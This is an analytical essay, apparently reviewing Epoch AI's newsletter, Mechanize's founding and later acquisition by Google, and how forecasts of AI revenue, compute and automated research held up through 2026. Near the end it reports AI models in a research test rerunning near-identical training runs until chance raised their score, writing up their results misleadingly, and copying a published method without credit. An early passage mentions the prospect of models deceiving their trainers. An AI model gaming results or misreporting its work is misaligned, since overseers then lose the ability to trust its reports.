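Readers replied that some dangers can't show up until models are more capable. A model has to be quite sophisticated to deceive its trainers, for example, so the absence of deception in weaker models is only weak evidence about stronger ones. Another reader thought the argument about alien preferences was a distraction, because a superintelligent person with ordinary selfish preferences would also be dangerous.

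The argument from evolution is the founders' best, because it identifies a real difference between the two processes. The cookie comparison is less convincing, because people know much more about why colleagues bring in food than about why a language model behaves well. Gradual improvement helps only if the serious problems appear while people can still correct them, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

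The bigger limitation is the essay's choice of opponent, because it has no answer to Kulveit's argument. That argument requires only that Mechanize succeed in making human labour unnecessary, not that AI have alien goals or kill anyone.

### Donors and salaries

Some of the anger was about Epoch's funding. Participants in the debate said that most of it came from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that also supported much of the research on AI safety. In early 2023, Epoch had asked for donations on an online forum for effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI risk, and it was still advertising jobs there in December 2024. Critics thought people who had benefited from this support should not now speed up AI.

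The strength of this complaint depends on what Epoch had promised. One person suggested that an organisation might owe its donors a refund if its views change after it has raised several years of funding. He did not claim that Epoch owed one, and he acknowledged that its donors had arguably received the research they paid for. Others doubted that Epoch had ever been a safety organisation. Ngo had described the founders as part of the AI safety community, but Besiroglu disputed this when they spoke. Ngo then conceded that they were a less central example, but still thought they had benefited enough from the community for his criticism to apply. Tao Lin, who had talked with all three over several years, said that they had never seemed opposed to faster AI development and that he didn't feel betrayed.

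One commenter later went further, implying that Open Philanthropy had chosen to fund Mechanize. When challenged, the commenter agreed that this was wrong and promised to correct it, but still thought it very likely that the grants had supported early work on the startup through the founders' salaries. The commenter had looked for evidence that the founders had worked on automating jobs while at Epoch, for example by building a benchmark of office work, and had found only research on automation's likely effects.

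In *What is Epoch?*, published on 5 June 2025, Epoch AI's director Jaime Sevilla mentioned that Epoch had piloted benchmarks for software engineering and remote work. These are close to what Mechanize sells, though he didn't say who had worked on them or whether Mechanize had used any of the results. He wrote that when staff want to make money from work they did at Epoch, Epoch "might negotiate deals with them at a fair price". Whether it made such a deal with Mechanize is not public. Because the founders planned to stay at Epoch for another month, it was probably paying two of them while they publicly ran a startup, but this doesn't show that they did the startup's work on Epoch's time.

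### Did the founders' views shape Epoch's research?

For readers of Gradient Updates, it matters more whether the same people's opinions had influenced what Epoch published. In April, Sevilla said publicly that he had helped start Epoch partly to get more evidence about AI risk, and had become more sceptical of that risk as he learned more. He favoured faster development on balance, partly so that people close to him would live to benefit, and he worried more about concentrated power and gradual disempowerment than about a violent AI takeover. He said these were not Epoch's views or his employees', and that he was staying at Epoch. He added that people who disagreed with him could still use its work. For example, the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI soon automates its own research, relied heavily on Epoch's data.

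In his June statement, Sevilla said that Epoch's staff were split on whether advancing AI would benefit society, and that Epoch itself was "decidedly neutral". It would take on projects that might speed up or slow down AI if their main purpose was to improve public understanding. It would not recommend policies, and it was "not a company incubator". Sevilla pointed out that another co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had left to start Apollo Research, which works on AI safety.

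Sevilla justified Epoch's mission by saying that people who know more about AI will make better decisions on average. One reader of the copy that Epoch AI posted on LessWrong doubted this, because three unusually well-informed Epoch employees had just made what the reader considered an incredibly bad decision. The reader assumed that founding Mechanize was a mistake, and three people are weak evidence about an average. But their departure shows that people with the same data can still disagree completely about what to do.

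Readers can learn from the newsletter's disclaimer whose opinions an essay contains, but not how those opinions affected which questions Epoch studied and which benchmarks it built. Besiroglu and Erdil were both senior enough to influence those choices without putting their opinions into anyone else's report.

The disclaimer that authors speak for themselves also doesn't cover their financial interests, which should be disclosed separately. Within weeks of their March essay, Erdil and Barnett had a company based on its argument and seven named investors. They had presumably been planning it for some time. In a related case, Sevilla admitted that Epoch had been wrong to tell contributors to its FrontierMath benchmark about OpenAI's funding only if they asked, and he promised to disclose who paid for future benchmarks. His statement contains no similar promise about authors' business plans.

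The founders were probably sincere. Erdil published very long timelines in 2023, well before Mechanize existed, and forecasting that full automation is 20 years away is a poor way to promote a company that sells it. Their opinions more likely led them to start the company than resulted from it. Readers can also check the calculations in their essays, which protects against bias better than a disclaimer would. But no public evidence establishes which questions Epoch might have studied under different people.

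### Mechanize and Erdil's timelines in late 2026

Mechanize stayed small but raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million in April 2026. In May it released GBA Eval, a benchmark that gives a coding agent 24 hours to write a Game Boy Advance emulator from scratch, according to 智东西's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026).

On 5 August, Business Insider reported that Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion with Mechanize. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026), Google would license Mechanize's technology non-exclusively and hire some of its staff. Google wanted to improve its coding agents, which lagged behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Mechanize had only about 35 employees (Dina, 2026, *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*), so the proposed price was more than $40 million per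 employee.

Google had completed the deal by 12 September, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), though the final price is unclear. Besiroglu had been at Google DeepMind since August, and more than ten Mechanize engineers had moved there too. Mechanize continues under a new chief executive.

The deal supports Aguirre's view that Mechanize was another entrant in the race to build general AI. Its founders had bet against the idea of "geniuses in a data center", and one of them now works for a lab led by Demis Hassabis, one of the people Erdil and Barnett had argued against. The deal doesn't show how much Mechanize sped up AI, since the price reflects what Google hoped to gain.

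Erdil's timelines have meanwhile shortened. When Patel interviewed him and Besiroglu in April 2025, they expected full automation in 2045 or later and did not find an intelligence explosion plausible. By November 2026, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040 (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). He also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. In his April 2025 essay, he had given a 10% chance of a large acceleration in software progress within ten years. The two events are defined differently, but the newer probability is twice as high for a period about a fifth as long.

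Patel had expected a debate between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, who puts the same probability above 50%. Instead, the two agreed that either number was high enough for society to need a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if superintelligence will require a global treaty. They still disagreed about how well future AI would treat people and how much can be inferred from the good behaviour of current models.

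In the 2025 interview, Erdil and Besiroglu said that AI was "very far" from being able to pick up a newly released computer game from the online store Steam and play it. Erdil now expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam by 2027.

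## Later issues and events test the forecasts, September 2025 to December 2026

### Did GPT-6 use more compute?

After Erdil left Epoch, the newsletter's other writers returned to one of his first subjects, the scale of OpenAI's models. In Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), published that September, Yafah Edelman, Denain, Sevilla and Ho said they thought GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, the model just before it. OpenAI had historically used about 100 times more for each new whole-number generation of GPT.

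Developers first pre-train a language model on a huge amount of text and then post-train it to solve problems and give useful answers. Most models used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training until about September 2024, when researchers developed the methods behind reasoning models. Those methods made post-training so effective that a developer could cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance. In the essay's example, a company that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training can get an equally good model by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

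OpenAI could have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5. Edelman and colleagues guessed that this would have needed more experiments, data and time than OpenAI could spare while Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding. Counting experiments, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

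They expected GPT-6 to use much more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5, because post-training compute couldn't keep growing quickly and remain a small share of the total. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at a hundredth of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training compute in eight months, and any further increase would add substantially to the cost of the whole run. They gave no probability, and warned that a shortage of good training data could limit the increase in compute.

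OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026 it scored 166 on Epoch's index of general capabilities, two points more than Claude Fable 5.1 and four more than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. A high score doesn't test the prediction, since GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks with less compute. OpenAI certainly had more chips to train with. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's total at about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, up from 400,000 a year earlier. But the essay also says Epoch has only limited data on the training compute of closed models since early 2025. The prediction is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI can score it yet, and the same is true of Erdil's forecasts of parameter counts.

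### A survey of 421 forecasters

Epoch had much better data for grading other people's forecasts. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, had asked 421 people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Most respondents were fairly junior and expected rapid progress. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

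| Question | Value when the survey ran | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
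| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The medians for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The review calls the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but Epoch later corrected the outcome from 66.3% to 72.6%, which makes the miss almost 13 percentage points. Forecasters did worst on Cybench, a test of hacking. Many had expected companies to avoid reporting high scores because they would attract scrutiny. Forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear threats to "high", which it did.

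The revenue forecast was much further off. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, but revenue grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion.

These results are awkward for Erdil, who based his long timelines on the view that high benchmark scores would translate slowly into useful work, not on low scores. If that were so, revenue should have lagged behind what the optimists expected. Instead, people who were probably more optimistic about AI than almost anyone else forecast the benchmarks well and underestimated revenue by nearly half.

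### Revenue keeps accelerating

Revenue grew even faster in 2026. In August, *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. The total had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. OpenAI's annualized revenue had risen from $13 billion to over $40 billion in twelve months, and Anthropic's had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July.

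This was an update of Epoch's own revenue trend. Epoch didn't compare it with Erdil's forecast, but the comparison is simple. In March 2025 he expected a leading AI company to have annual revenue of $30 billion to $100 billion by 2028 or 2029. By the summer of 2026, two companies had reached that range in annualized revenue. A growing company's annualized revenue is higher than what it takes in over a full year, but at these growth rates full-year revenue catches up within months, so his forecast was still too slow.

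His expected slowdown fits this series even worse. If revenue had been $6.5 billion and tripling annually at the start of 2025, and its growth rate had then fallen by 30% with every doubling, as he assumed for Nvidia, it would have reached about $27 billion by August 2026, roughly a quarter of the real figure. The reader who answered Erdil by extrapolating $20 billion of AI revenue at a steady tripling came much closer, with a trend that gives about $86 billion.

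Josh You and Bye didn't conclude that the growth would last. They suggested that coding agents had become good enough to be widely useful around the end of 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and that this had caused a spurt like the one after ChatGPT, when OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023 before its growth slowed to threefold. They also noticed a possible slowdown within 2026, as combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter but took around four months to double again. If it kept tripling every year, it would equal today's world economy in about six years, so growth has to slow by then unless AI transforms the economy.

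Erdil's forecast looks better, however, on the measure he used, Nvidia's revenue. According to Epoch AI's May 2026 essay, Nvidia's AI sales jumped in 2023 and then settled to growth of about 70% a year. At that rate they double every 16 months, slower than the doubling time of about a year that Erdil started from. He had also considered that revenue might rise by a fixed amount each quarter. Starting from $100 billion in 2024, revenue would reach about $260 billion in 2026 on that path, compared with $289 billion at 70% annual growth. The estimate is too rough to distinguish between the two paths, which separate clearly only from 2027.

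The AI companies could outgrow the chip industry because they started with a small share of its output. OpenAI and Anthropic used perhaps 15–20% of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025. If they had 20% and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's supply tripled, they would be using about 80% of it within five years. Further quadrupling would require investment in chips and data centres to more than double every year, from a level that may already be around $1 trillion in 2027. According to Epoch's essay, this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. The chip constraint Erdil emphasised may therefore still slow AI down, but later than he thought.

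### Revenue per chip

Erdil also claimed that the industry earned about $10,000 a year per H100 equivalent, and that better models had hardly changed this. Josh You and Bye cite an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that all generative AI had annualized revenue of about $175 billion in June 2026. Companies had bought chips equal to around 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Dividing the revenue by the number of chips gives about $8,750 per H100 equivalent, close to Erdil's figure.

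This calculation isn't Epoch's, and its chip count is half a year older than its revenue figure. Global computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, the 20 million chips would have become 32 million by June, which would lower the result to $5,400. But about 16 million of the 20 million were probably running at the end of 2025, and counting only those would raise the result to $10,900. Many of the chips also do unrelated work, such as choosing which posts appear on Instagram.

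A better comparison is between the leading companies' revenue and the chips they use themselves. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had at least 2.7 million H100 equivalents and $30 billion of annualized revenue, or at most about $11,000 per H100 equivalent. In the eight months since, their revenue has grown 3.5-fold. If their computing power is quadrupling annually, as Epoch's May essay suggests, it grew about 2.5-fold in that time, and their revenue per chip rose by about 40%.

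That last figure is uncertain. Epoch calls its estimates of each company's chips tentative. Anthropic also counts the full price of its sales through cloud providers, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Chip rental prices rose by about 30% in 2026, which could account for much of the increase. Erdil's number has held up to within a factor of two, but because chip prices affect it this much, it remains weak evidence of how productive AI is.

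### Can AI research speed itself up?

Revenue is weak evidence about whether a software-only singularity will happen, which Erdil and Barnett had doubted because researchers need computing power for experiments. Ho and Whitfill re-examined the evidence, including Epoch's own, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (November 2025). Whitfill had co-written the August study in which two models gave opposite results.

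The usual approach is to estimate the returns to research, r. Doubling research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2 to the power r, so the feedback loop speeds up if r is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Epoch's estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models have central values above 1, but their ranges include values below 1.

Ho and Whitfill thought neither the data nor the model was reliable. Counting published papers on language misses ideas borrowed from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision, while counting only the staff and chips of AI companies misses academic research. Researchers also lack a fine-grained record of software efficiency, so they assume it grows at a constant rate. The model, which an economist built for inputs growing by a few percent a year, puts no limit on how much research can happen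 in parallel. With enough researchers, it predicts nearly infinite progress at once, even though experiments take time to run.

Their appendix shows how much r depends on computing power. At OpenAI, compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models improved threefold. If compute gets two-thirds of the weight, these figures imply an r of about 0.95. But if the supply of computing power stays fixed and only the number of AI researchers grows, only the remaining third counts, and r falls to about 0.3. Even Epoch's higher estimates fall below 1 after this correction. The formula treats researchers and compute as better substitutes than Erdil and Barnett had assumed, so the result favours their conclusion. But it still relies on the data that Ho and Whitfill had just criticised.

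They proposed experiments instead. One would give groups of researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how many useful algorithms each group finds. Another would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones, and a third would separate the effect of better training data from that of better algorithms. Tests at the largest scale require as much compute as training a leading model, which few organisations can afford. One reader doubted that such experiments would add much to existing research, and preferred to study what keeps AI from doing particular research tasks.

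A year later, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published findings from 11 weeks of studying Anthropic's internal data and from interviews with about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with research, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

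Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Outsiders can't check the more important claim, which is about the cause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. An acceleration alone would not show that AI was doing the research, since Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* had already found that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived.

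If METR is right, researchers must be getting far more than twice as much done, according to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She reasoned that software is only one source of better models, so it would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Labour is only one input to software. If it matters as much as computing power, its contribution has to rise by the square of the software speedup, or four to nine times. She raised this to about ten times because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve times.

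Erdil and Barnett's formula also allows this. With their elasticity of 0.7, ten times the research effort makes software progress 2.4 times as fast, which is within Cotra's range. The two models diverge only at higher speeds. Tripling the pace takes nine times the labour in Cotra's model and about 26 times in theirs. In April 2025, Erdil had also considered a much larger speedup, giving a 10% chance of a tenfold acceleration within a decade. METR's finding makes that look more likely, but it is still far short of tenfold.

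### Research first, or ordinary jobs first?

Faster research is a bigger problem for the order of events that the March 2025 essay predicted. Erdil and Barnett had argued that by the time AI could do research, it would already have taken over many jobs that are more routine. Critics replied that AI companies would automate their own work first, and they now have the stronger case. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had passed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July.

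But AI still couldn't do a whole research project well. In a test they described in October 2026, Owen and Bye gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a post-training method. They compared the results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. In that method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 35% of the published method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after allowing for how much Sol's method slowed training. Sol appears to have copied older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both wrote up their results misleadingly.

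The paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, but they still fell short of its result. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the published method without crediting it. Owen and Bye concluded that AI has trouble both generating ideas and carrying them out, though they noted that recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have. The test covered only one research problem, so the percentages could be quite different on another.

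The two findings are compatible if AI does much of the programming and people still choose the ideas and check the results. Epoch's data offers some support for this. The share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's Codex software completed very demanding pieces of code rose from about 2% to 8% in a year. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains why the remaining human work could limit progress: if some steps stay slow, even a hundredfold speed-up of the others makes the whole process only a little faster.

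Erdil and Barnett can also point out that their prediction was narrower. They predicted that waves of job losses and a shift in public opinion would come before explosive growth or rapid medical progress, and a twofold acceleration inside one company isn't either of those later developments.

The waves themselves are hard to see so far. At the end of 2025, hardly any Americans named technology as the country's biggest problem. Some forecasters had expected far more to do so because they thought AI would disrupt the job market. In August 2026, Josh You and Bye still listed broad automation of white-collar work among possible future thresholds. Customers were paying $175 billion for generative AI, less than 1% of the $20 trillion that Erdil had associated with automating all remote work. AI that costs less than the people it replaces could displace more work than that share suggests, but probably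 not enough to count as several waves.

Much of the new revenue came from coding agents, which people use for ordinary software work as well as for AI research. That fits the essay's claim that AI earns most of its money by doing jobs rather than by making discoveries. It supports the word "broad" less well, because programming is only one occupation, and the one that AI companies understand best.
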